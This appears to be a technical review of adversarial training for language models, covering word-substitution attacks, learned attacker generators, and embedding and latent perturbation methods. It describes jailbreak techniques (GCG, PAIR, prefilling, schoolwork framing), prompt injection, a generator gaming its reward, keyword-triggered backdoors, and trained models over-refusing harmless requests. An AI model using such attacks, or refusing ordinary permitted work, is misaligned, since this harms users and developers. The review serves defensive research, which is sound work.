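# Constrained Perturbation and Learned Generators in Adversarial Training of Language Models

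## Adversarial training and two ways to produce its examples

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers look for inputs on which the model fails, pair each one with the output it should have produced, and train the model on those pairs. The method was developed mainly for image classifiers, which researchers in the early 2010s could fool by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Developers of large language models, the text-writing networks behind chatbots and software agents, now use it to teach their models to refuse dangerous requests and ignore instructions that strangers have planted in a web page or email.

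Most of the difficulty in adversarial training lies in finding inputs that make the model fail. One approach starts from an existing training sample and searches for a small change that causes a failure, such as a swapped word. This change is called a constrained perturbation because the search stays within limits the developer set in advance. The other approach trains a second model, called a learned generator, to write whole prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one such generator, which the company trained to find weaknesses in its models before wide release. When a generator learns from a reward for making a particular model fail, researchers call the generator the attacker and the target model the defender.

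### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the perturbation approach into the form that most later work starts from. Write θ for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), x for a training input, y for its correct output, and L for the loss, a score that rises as the model's output gets worse. Ordinary training picks θ to make the average loss small. Adversarial training lets an adversary alter each input first:

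$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

D is the data distribution, δ is a perturbation, and Δ is the set of perturbations the developer allows. For each sample, the inner step attacks the current model by searching Δ for the δ that gives the highest loss. The outer step then adjusts θ to lower the loss at that δ. The two steps repeat, with a new search each time because the old δ may no longer give the highest loss.

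The inner step works well on images. Pixel values are continuous, so the gradient of the loss shows which way to change each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a series of such steps and pulls the image back into Δ whenever a step leaves it. PGD might still miss the true maximum, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that PGD rarely misses a perturbation with a much higher loss. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best model for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy, and their model for small colour photographs kept 46%.

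This objective is attractive because solving it provides a guarantee. If the loss is small at the inner maximum, it is small for every perturbation in Δ, including those nobody has tried. The guarantee does not cover perturbations outside Δ.

A learned generator replaces the search with a model π_φ, which has parameters φ of its own and writes the prompt x:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\phi},\; y\sim p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[L(x,y)\big]$$

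Here p_θ is the defender and y is its reply to the prompt, whereas earlier y was a correct answer known in advance. L measures how bad that reply is, usually as scored by another model acting as judge. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with a reward that the attacker tries to lower and the defender tries to raise, and they ask what would follow if the two reached an equilibrium. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) give each side a separate reward to maximise. They also add a penalty that grows as either model drifts from a reference copy, which keeps the attacker's prompts close to readable text.

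A perturbation search starts over for each sample. An attacker retains in φ what it has learned from earlier prompts, so it can write a new one without a search. It can also produce any text, since no Δ restricts it. But the expected loss is highest when π_φ puts all its probability on the most effective prompt (or, if it rewrites seed requests, on the most effective rewriting of each). Because the objective alone doesn't reward variety, an attacker can end up producing a narrow range of prompts even without a constraint.

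### From images to text

Gradient search is much less effective on text because a language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and there is nothing in between one token and another. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "robust" as an example: one can change a letter or substitute a near synonym, but neither edit reliably raises the loss. There are also too many possible edits to try them all. With n substitutes for each of m words, a sentence has (n+1)^m versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰ for 20 words with 10 substitutes each. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as changing the most influential words first. Another method is to perturb the embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before processing them. Embeddings are continuous, so gradient search works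 on them, but a perturbed vector may not match any text that a person could type.

For models that write free text, it is also hard to specify what the search should maximise. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is pessimistic about the whole field, notes that no formula for "harmful" exists. Attack algorithms have had to use proxies, such as the probability that the reply opens with words of agreement. Even with these proxies, according to the paper, search over discrete tokens came close to random guessing, and in early 2025 human experts were still finding attacks that automated methods missed.

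The aim of training also changed. An image classifier should give a photograph of a cat the same label after a slight change to its pixels, and the limit on δ is meant to ensure that this label is still correct. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the requirement on a chat model, which should not produce harmful content whatever the prompt. Under that requirement, a prompt matters only as a trigger for harmful content, so it need not resemble an earlier prompt or preserve its meaning. The original reason for keeping δ small therefore no longer applies.

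Rando and colleagues doubt that the new aim is easier than the old one, even if the model only has to avoid certain outputs regardless of context. A user can break a harmful request into questions that each look innocent, and it is then unclear which reply broke the rule. Their objection seems right for knowledge that comes in pieces, but weaker for a single forbidden act such as sending a file to an outsider.

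The complaint that small perturbations are too narrow a threat predates chatbots. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) observed that a classifier hardened against small changes to every pixel may still fail when the picture is rotated slightly. They proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that human judges agreed was clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle. The defending model could abstain when unsure, but had to reach 80% accuracy on ordinary pictures. A single confident mistake counted as a defeat, and the main prize was for the first defence to remain undefeated for 90 days. For the warm-up round, which used three fixed attacks, the organisers predicted that many entries would be tailored to those attacks and fail against others.

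### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and how to count successes

Research on attacks against language models focuses mainly on jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey, often placed in a web page, a file or the output of a software tool. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a jailbreak as a user acting against the intent of the model's designer, and prompt injection as an outsider acting against the intent of the user, who may never see the injected text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes prompt injection to the fact that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website treats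 a visitor's input as a database command.

Either kind can be static or adaptive. Static attacks are written in advance, often against older models, while adaptive attacks change in response to the defence or the model's output. Nasr and colleagues hold that only adaptive attackers with ample computing power give a fair measure of robustness, because a developer can block a fixed list of prompts without stopping anything else. The distinction also applies to training, where the examples may be static or may change as the model does.

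The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of either attempts or test cases in which it works. These two fractions can differ widely. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of attempts. If a tester makes 50 independent attempts at each request and counts the request as broken after one success, the ASR is about 92%. Two studies could therefore correctly report 5% and 92% for the same attack on the same model.

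Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) also requires deciding what counts as a success. Most studies leave this to a judge model, but Rando and colleagues point out that many judging setups count every reply that isn't a refusal, even when its content is harmless, which inflates the ASR. A developer can also reduce the ASR to zero by training the model to refuse everything, so a low ASR means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Researchers usually measure over-refusal on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, or on similar collections.

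### Coverage and adaptivity

The coverage and adaptivity of training examples strongly affect what a model gains from them. Coverage is the share of potential attacks on the model that the examples represent. Adaptivity is how much the examples change in response to the current defender.

Low coverage leads to failures on ordinary prompts. Hu and colleagues describe models that refuse an elaborate, machine-optimised attack but comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense. They attribute this to training that lowers the worst-case loss around a fixed set of samples (the empirical robust risk) but leaves the loss over language as people actually use it (the population robust risk) high. Developers cannot eliminate the difference between these two risks by listing inputs. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, argues that the input space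 is so large that there will always be a gap between the failures developers find and those they did not foresee. The practical goal is to shrink that gap and estimate its size.

Suppose a model fails on 2% of harmful requests phrased much like those in its training data, and on 50% of those phrased in other ways. If 40% of real harmful requests use unfamiliar phrasings, the overall failure rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 50%, or 21.2%. On a test set with only familiar phrasings, the measured rate would be 2%. Eliminating every failure on familiar phrasings would lower the overall rate only to 20%, whereas halving the failures on unfamiliar ones would lower it to 11.2%.

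The attacker needs to adapt because the defender changes. Liu and colleagues object to the common practice of training an attacker against a frozen model and then patching the model, because the attacker specialises in weaknesses that the patch removes. The attacker's later prompts therefore do little to improve the defender.

Keeping up with the defender and covering many types of attack are separate properties. PGD recomputes δ against the current parameters at every step, so it adapts about as fast as any method can, but δ never leaves Δ. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points to search methods that fill a large archive with many types of attack, but they find all of them against one unchanging target, so the archive becomes outdated as the defender improves.

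Learned attackers that train alongside the defender should do well on both counts but often don't. Yu and colleagues describe strategy collapse, in which the attacker converges on a few kinds of rewriting that earn high reward. To measure it, they sort attacks into 120 cells (12 categories of harm by 10 styles of attack) and divide the entropy of the attacker's distribution over them by the maximum possible, log 120. The score ranges from 0 for a single cell to 1 for an even spread, and an attacker that used six cells equally would score about 0.37. The score measures variety only within the grid, so it would miss an eleventh style of attack, and DACE relies on the attacker to declare each prompt's cell. It is still a better guide than variety of wording, which an attacker can increase by rephrasing one idea.

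The number of examples is also a poor guide. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reported on research in which training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a larger set may consist of one attack repeated many times. A large set can also miss a rare strategy. If a hypothetical generator uses a strategy once in 1,000 prompts, 1,000 independent draws have about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing it entirely. Drawing 3,000 prompts cuts that chance to 5%. But if training the generator for reward has reduced the strategy's frequency to once in 100,000 prompts, 3,000 draws will miss it 97% of the time.

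An adaptive attacker can even undo the defender's earlier gains. As the attacker moves on to new weaknesses, old attacks drop out of the training data, and the defender may lose its resistance to them. Yu and colleagues call this adversarial forgetting and define it as a rise over time in average ASR on replayed attacks that once succeeded. To counter it, they archive successful attacks and mix them with new ones during training.

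## Word substitution in text classifiers

Between about 2018 and 2021, research on adversarial training for text dealt mostly with classifiers, models that assign a passage a label such as "positive review" or "sports news". The usual target was BERT, a network that Google released in 2018 and researchers adapted to one labelling task at a time. Attacks replaced a few words in a passage with near synonyms until the label changed.

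This line of work has continued on a smaller scale. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares a new attack with two word-substitution methods from 2020 and 2021. *S-GBT* (2026) pursues certified robustness, a proof that no permitted substitution can change the classifier's answer.

### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library that builds 16 published attacks from the same four parts. The goal function determines whether an attack has succeeded, for instance by checking whether the label has changed. The transformation generates possible edits, such as swapping a word for one with a similar embedding. The constraints rule out edits that alter the meaning or break the grammar. The search method selects which edits to try and in what order. In the min-max objective,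 the transformation and constraints together define Δ, and the search method replaces PGD.

One of these attacks is TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It is designed for an attacker who can see the classifier's confidence in each label but not its parameters. One of the paper's examples is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack succeeds if the classifier labels the altered review positive.

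TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each one in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls:

$$I(w) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

X is the sentence, X∖w is the sentence without the word w, and F_Y is the classifier's confidence in the correct label Y. Suppose this confidence is 95% for the full review, 70% without "contrived" and 94% without "characters". "Contrived" then scores 0.25 and "characters" 0.01. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. TextFooler then excludes function words such as "the" and tries to replace the remaining words in order, starting with the highest score.

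For each word, TextFooler collects up to 50 of the nearest words in a set of embeddings designed to place synonyms together, and keeps those with the same part of speech. It tries each one in the sentence and discards any version that a separate sentence encoder scores as too far from the original in meaning. If any remaining versions flip the label, TextFooler returns the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves to the next word. In the published example, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully", and the classifier's prediction changed.

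This search is greedy. It settles one word before trying the next and never goes back. An exhaustive search would be impractical even with few substitutes. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) count (M+1)^N − 1 altered sentences, excluding the original, for N words with M substitutes each. For 20 words with 5 substitutes each, that is about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ sentences, which would take 116 years to classify at a million per second. A greedy search of the same sentence needs at most 20 deletions and 100 substitutions.

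On film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, making 166 queries per review. Most of this drop comes from ranking the words to choose which ones to change. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

### Making the search cheap enough for training

Training requires thousands of adversarial examples, preferably new ones as the model changes. In a single attempt, Jin and colleagues took examples that had fooled BERT, added them to its training data, retrained it from scratch and repeated the attack. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

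Yoo and Qi designed A2T (Attacking to Training), an attack that uses less time and memory, so that they could run it repeatedly. A2T measures each word's importance by the size of the loss gradient at its embedding, rather than by deleting words one at a time. Computing the gradients takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole text. A2T also uses a smaller sentence encoder that needs a tenth of the memory. On 1,000 long film reviews, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds. Switching to gradients cut this to 8,760 seconds, and the full A2T attack took 5,988.

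At those speeds, attacking all 20,000 reviews in Yoo and Qi's training set once would take four days with TextFooler and 33 hours with A2T. They reduced the work further by stopping each round once the number of successful examples reached 20% of the size of the training set. In their test on film reviews, this share produced a more robust model than larger shares did. They ran a new round before each of three passes through the data, so the examples adapted to the model, but far less often than in PGD training on images.

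The table gives attack success rates for BERT before and after this training. Each figure is the percentage of attacked test samples for which the attack found a successful version. IMDB contains long film reviews, MR contains short ones, and Yelp contains business reviews. BAE takes its substitutes from a language model's predictions, while PWWS and PSO take theirs from hand-built lexical databases.

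| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

Yoo and Qi emphasise that the training helped against attacks it hadn't used. It did in nearly every case, but outside IMDB most of the drops in attack success were smaller than four percentage points. TextFooler remained very effective even though it draws its substitutes from the same embeddings as A2T.

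After the training, ordinary accuracy rose from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB and slightly on MR and Yelp, and fell only from 90.29% to 90.16% on SNLI.

Yoo and Qi's results also show that testing with a static attack can make a model look much more robust than testing with an adaptive one. They collected TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary IMDB model and gave them to the A2T-trained model, which classified 94% of them correctly. When they ran TextFooler again, directly against the A2T-trained model, it succeeded on 66% of reviews.

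### Loose and tight constraints

All of this training assumes that an altered sentence should keep its original label. Jin and colleagues had checked this with human judges, who rated the similarity of original and altered film reviews at 0.91 out of 1. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that people tend to rate sentences as similar when they share most of their words, so they asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning instead. On a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28. In half of the examples, a grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

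In one of the obvious failures, TextFooler changed a review's praise for a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling" and a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and most readers would also judge the new sentence negative. This counts as a success under TextFooler's criteria, and a developer who trained on the example would teach the model to label the new sentence positive.

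Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but tightens its constraints. They added the grammar checker and used human ratings to set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.9 between a word and its substitute, and at 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. People now agreed, on average, that the examples preserved the meaning. But the attack success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR, and from 85–95% to 5–15% on the other four datasets. Removing only the word-similarity threshold brought the MR figure back to 52.9%, which shows that much of TextFooler's success had depended on substitutes that were not really synonyms.

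Loose constraints also explained why TextFooler had appeared to beat an older genetic-algorithm attack. Under identical constraints, the genetic algorithm did slightly better (95.0% against 91.1% on MR) but used over 40 times as many queries.

The group next used both sets of examples for training. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 MR reviews, and TFAdjusted produced only 825. Adding the TextFooler examples to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding the TFAdjusted examples slightly raised it. Wrong labels are the most likely reason the TextFooler examples lowered accuracy, but that set was also nine times as large. A fair test would have used 825 examples of each kind.

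Neither set of examples made BERT significantly more robust, which contradicts Jin and colleagues' result. Morris and colleagues averaged over five training runs, found that results varied widely between runs, and suggested that the earlier gain may have come from a single lucky run. Both teams had added a fixed batch of examples once. In the *TextAttack* experiments, Morris and colleagues instead replaced the whole training set with TextFooler examples and periodically regenerated them against the current model, a small recurrent network. The network's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. This suggests that regenerating examples as the model changes can make it more robust even when many of the examples are flawed, but with a large loss of ordinary accuracy.

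A variant of A2T provides further evidence against loose substitutes. It replaces words with ones that a language model predicts will fit the context. Such replacements can easily reverse the meaning, since "bad" fits "the film was ___" as well as "good" does. Training with this variant lowered BERT's accuracy on all four datasets, including by 2.4 points on SNLI, while standard A2T lowered it only on SNLI, by 0.1 points.

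In word substitution, the constraints determine which attacks the training covers and are also the only reason to believe the labels are correct. Tight constraints leave few examples to learn from, while looser ones cover more attacks but produce more wrong labels. No single setting suits every task. Jin and colleagues point out that replacing "kid" with "girl" may not affect the sentiment of a review, but it changes whether "a kid is running" follows from another sentence.

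### Generators that stay near a sample

A learned generator can work under the same kind of limits. Let g_φ be a model that takes a training sample x and produces an altered version, and let N(x) be the set of versions the constraints allow. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,\, g_{\phi}(x),\, y)\big] \quad \text{with } g_{\phi}(x)\in N(x)$$

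Unlike an attacker that can write any prompt, this generator must stay within the neighbourhood of x, and it still relies on the original label y.

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained such a generator by reinforcement learning, starting from a model that paraphrases sentences. The reward is essentially

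$$r(x,x') = \delta(x,x')\,\big[f(x)_y - f(x')_y\big]$$

with a scaling factor, a floor of zero and an upper cap. The bracket is the fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct label when the paraphrase x′ replaces x. The factor δ is 1 if x′ meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, so an invalid paraphrase earns nothing however badly it misleads the classifier. One constraint rejects paraphrases that another model judges likely to contradict the original. Others require similar meaning and acceptable English.

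The generator wrote 48 paraphrases of each test sentence, and the attack succeeded if at least one was valid and fooled the classifier. On short film reviews, this training raised the success rate from 14.5% to 85.5%. TextFooler, under the same constraints, reached 67.7% with an average of 52 queries. The strongest search reached 93.9% but needed 976 queries. The comparison of query counts somewhat favors the generator, because its 48 queries exclude those it made during training.

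In early runs, the generator also learned to exploit the reward by producing very short sentences or by adding a word such as "nonetheless" to soften a review, so Roth and colleagues added constraints against both. Even so, in a small human check on financial news, only 59% of the generator's successful examples kept the original label, compared with 50% for the strongest search. About four in ten of the generator's examples would therefore have the wrong label if used for training. Roth and colleagues measured only the attack and did not retrain the classifier.

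*A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) trains an agent to attack translation systems instead of classifiers. The agent moves through a sentence from left to right, either keeping each token or replacing it with one that has a nearby embedding. A second network ends the attempt if the altered sentence no longer matches its reference translation. The agent receives a reward for preserving that match and for lowering the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations.

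The researchers generated an altered version of each of 1.3 million Chinese training sentences and trained the system further on the original and altered pairs together. Its score on attacked text rose from 35.48 to 40.31, while its score on clean text fell from 44.06 to 43.60. The gain was much larger than the loss, but the same agent produced both the attacked text and the training examples, and the researchers did not train a new agent against the improved system.

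A generator can also perturb embeddings instead of words. In *Generative Adversarial Training Can Improve Neural Language Models*, Movahedi and Shakery (2022) trained a small network to output a vector to add to each word's embedding, penalizing vectors that were too long relative to the embedding. They trained this network to raise a language model's loss while training the language model to lower it. This added about 20% to training time, whereas computing the perturbations from gradients roughly doubles it.

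They aimed to predict ordinary text better and did not test robustness. Perplexity, which falls as a model predicts text better, dropped from 57.30 to 55.46 on one standard test and from 65.80 to 62.65 on another. This fits Altinisik and colleagues' finding that, in sentiment classifiers, perturbing embeddings improved performance on unseen data, while changing the words themselves improved robustness more. Later work applied gradient search on embeddings to chat models.

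### Inputs that are not edits

Training a model on small edits may not protect it against other ways of altering the same text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that score text, including rerankers, which put search results in order. When an unrelated sentence was inserted into a relevant passage, an ordinary reranker wrongly raised the passage's score 21.1% of the time. The rate was 23.0% after training on simple character and word edits, and 21.8% after training on gradient-guided token swaps. Training on inserted sentences cut it to 0.2%, but did not make the reranker harder to fool with word edits. In reward models, which grade a chatbot's replies, training on inserted sentences did give some protection against edits.

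When a sentence is inserted into a passage, the developer still has the original passage and a known correct ranking, but a new request to a chatbot may come with neither. If the request lies outside the neighbourhood N(x) of every training example x, neither a better search nor a generator confined to those neighbourhoods will produce it, and the developer has no existing label to reuse.

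## Perturbing embeddings: CAT, LAT and MixAT

The right reply to a dangerous request is still a refusal after the request is reworded, so rewording does not create the wrong labels that were a problem for word substitution. Adversarial training of chat models is limited instead by the compute needed to search for adversarial prompts, because the search has to run thousands of times on a model with billions of parameters.

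Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, faced this computing burden when they put a token search inside the training loop. (HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful requests with a standard procedure for testing attacks, and most later studies draw on it.) Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to a request and repeatedly swaps them, guided by gradients, to make a compliant reply more probable. One such attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Training on eight fresh attacks at each of 500 steps would therefore have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

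Their training method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attacks instead. Each step draws eight from the pool, improves them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 steps, R2D2 restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. This cut training time to 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of test cases against the trained model, compared with 30–32% against Meta's smaller Llama 2 chat models. The training helped less against attacks that look nothing like GCG's strings, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies.

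### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced GCG with gradient search on embeddings. In their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), each harmful example consists of a request x, a harmful reply ŷ and a refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." CAT looks up the embeddings E(x) of the request's tokens and adds a vector δᵢ to each. It then moves these vectors for ten gradient steps in whichever direction makes ŷ more probable, keeping the length of each within a limit ε. The search approximates

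$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\; \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)$$

The model's parameters θ do not change during this search. CAT then holds δ* fixed and updates θ to lower three losses together:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\sim D}\big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}_{\text{toward}}+\underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}_{\text{away}}\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_u}\big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{utility}}\big]$$

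The toward loss raises the probability of the refusal and the away loss lowers that of the harmful reply. The utility loss trains the model on ordinary conversations, D_u, at a ratio of seven to every harmful request. Without it, a model could satisfy the other two losses by refusing everything. (In practice the toward and away losses each get half the weight of the utility loss.)

The away loss has no lower bound. Halving a probability of one in a million lowers the loss as much as halving a probability of one in two, so training can keep pushing down probabilities that are already tiny. In early runs this loss dominated, and models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs beyond which further reductions in the loss get almost no weight.

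They also devised a version that needs no ordinary conversations. Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, p₀:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here h measures how far training has shifted the odds from the harmful reply towards the refusal. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of the refusal over the harmful reply are e², or about 7.4, times what they were in the original model. Shifting the odds further raises the loss, which discourages blanket refusal.

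Ten gradient steps take 20 passes through the model, ten forward and ten backward. Five rounds of GCG take 2,570, because each round tries 512 candidate swaps. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT, so R2D2 takes about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT. Their count assumes that R2D2 runs for 2,000 steps, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500. At 500 steps, the ratios would be about 75 and 177.

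The table shows results for three models. Each cell gives the result for the original model, then after CAT, then after CAPO. The attack columns give the percentage of 40 HarmBench requests on which the attack worked, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column gives the percentage of everyday requests, such as a request for a story, that the model answered.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
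|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 / 5 / 17.5 | 27.5 / 15 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 / 5 / 0 | 40 / 40 / 0 | 97.5 / 65 / 90 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 / 17.5 / 20 | 90 / 77.5 / 7.5 | 100 / 100 / 64 |

CAT cut GCG's success sharply on all three models, although its training included no GCG strings. It did not reduce PAIR's success on Phi-3-mini and reduced it only a little on Mistral. CAPO nearly eliminated PAIR's successes, but the Mistral model trained with it refused more than a third of the harmless requests.

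The perturbations caused the gain in robustness. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but without any attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. Even with a single gradient step per attack instead of ten, it fell by 62.5 points.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by less than four points in all these runs. Conversational ability declined more on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores replies out of 10. CAT lowered Gemma's score from 5.8 to 4.6 and Mistral's from 6.7 to 5.8.

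Exam scores can also hide over-refusal. Researchers usually run these exams without the chat formatting that marks a user's message, but the refusals mostly appear when it is present. With chat formatting, an R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions and a CAT model refused 217, while the original model refused none. R2D2 also answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues traced this to the training data, in which nearly every harmful request is a command. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the user added "Could you please", and the same change in wording had the same effect on harmful requests.

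### Latent adversarial training

CAT alters only the vectors that enter the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alter what the model computes from them. A language model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs this running total, called the residual stream, partway up the stack. Let f be the layers below the perturbation and g the layers above it. Then

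$$\min_\theta \sum L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^{*}),\,y\big),\qquad \delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big)$$

The method searches for the perturbation δ that makes the harmful reply ŷ most likely, then trains the model to refuse despite it. Earlier work on LAT used an untargeted search, which only pushes the model away from the correct reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the untargeted search protected about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others. They perturb four layers at once (8, 16, 24 and 30 in a Llama model), only at the prompt's token positions, and limit the perturbation separately in each layer.

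LAT can put layer 16 into states that no list of input vectors would produce, whereas CAT can only produce states that the model computes from such a list. LAT's set of perturbations still does not contain CAT's, because a small change at the input may grow by layer 16 into one larger than LAT allows there. The argument for perturbing later layers is that they represent text more abstractly, so a small perturbation might correspond to a large change of wording. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the internal mechanisms behind harmful behaviour, and say that their results support this hypothesis but do not confirm it.

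The researchers compared plain refusal training on Llama 3 8B with a combination of refusal training, embedding perturbations and LAT. They used a judge model to determine which attacks had succeeded, and averaged the success rates over three training runs. GCG's success rate was 19.7% on the original model, 3.9% after refusal training and 0.9% after the combination. For PAIR, the rates were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%. Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, was the most successful attack against both the original model and the combination, with rates of 48.8%, 13.5% and 6.8%. The combination lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points. It clearly beat refusal training, but the comparison didn't include embedding perturbations without LAT, so it doesn't show how much LAT's deeper perturbations added. The researchers could still get harmful answers with handwritten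 prompts, for instance by presenting a request as schoolwork.

Experiments on backdoors give better evidence for LAT itself. Another team had trained five models to give harmful replies whenever a secret keyword appeared in the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove this behaviour without using the keyword, by training the models to prefer harmless replies to harmful ones. They then scored replies to prompts containing the keyword, with higher scores for safer replies. One model scored −12.9 at the start, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after preference training with LAT. LAT greatly reduced the backdoor behaviour in all five models. It required examples of the kind of reply to suppress but not of the trigger, so it is useful when a developer can list bad outputs more easily than the prompts that cause them.

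Sheshadri and colleagues found LAT hard to tune, with results that depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation. Liu and colleagues later compared a LAT-trained model with their own method, Self-RedTeam, and found the LAT-trained model prone to over-refusal (this comparison is covered below).

### Training on inputs that nobody could type

It is odd that any of this works, because the perturbed embeddings match no real text and stay very close to the embeddings they started from. In most of the CAT runs, ε was 5–10% of the average embedding norm, which is probably too little to turn one token into another. A GCG string or a PAIR rewrite moves the prompt much further than that, so the min-max guarantee doesn't cover either attack.

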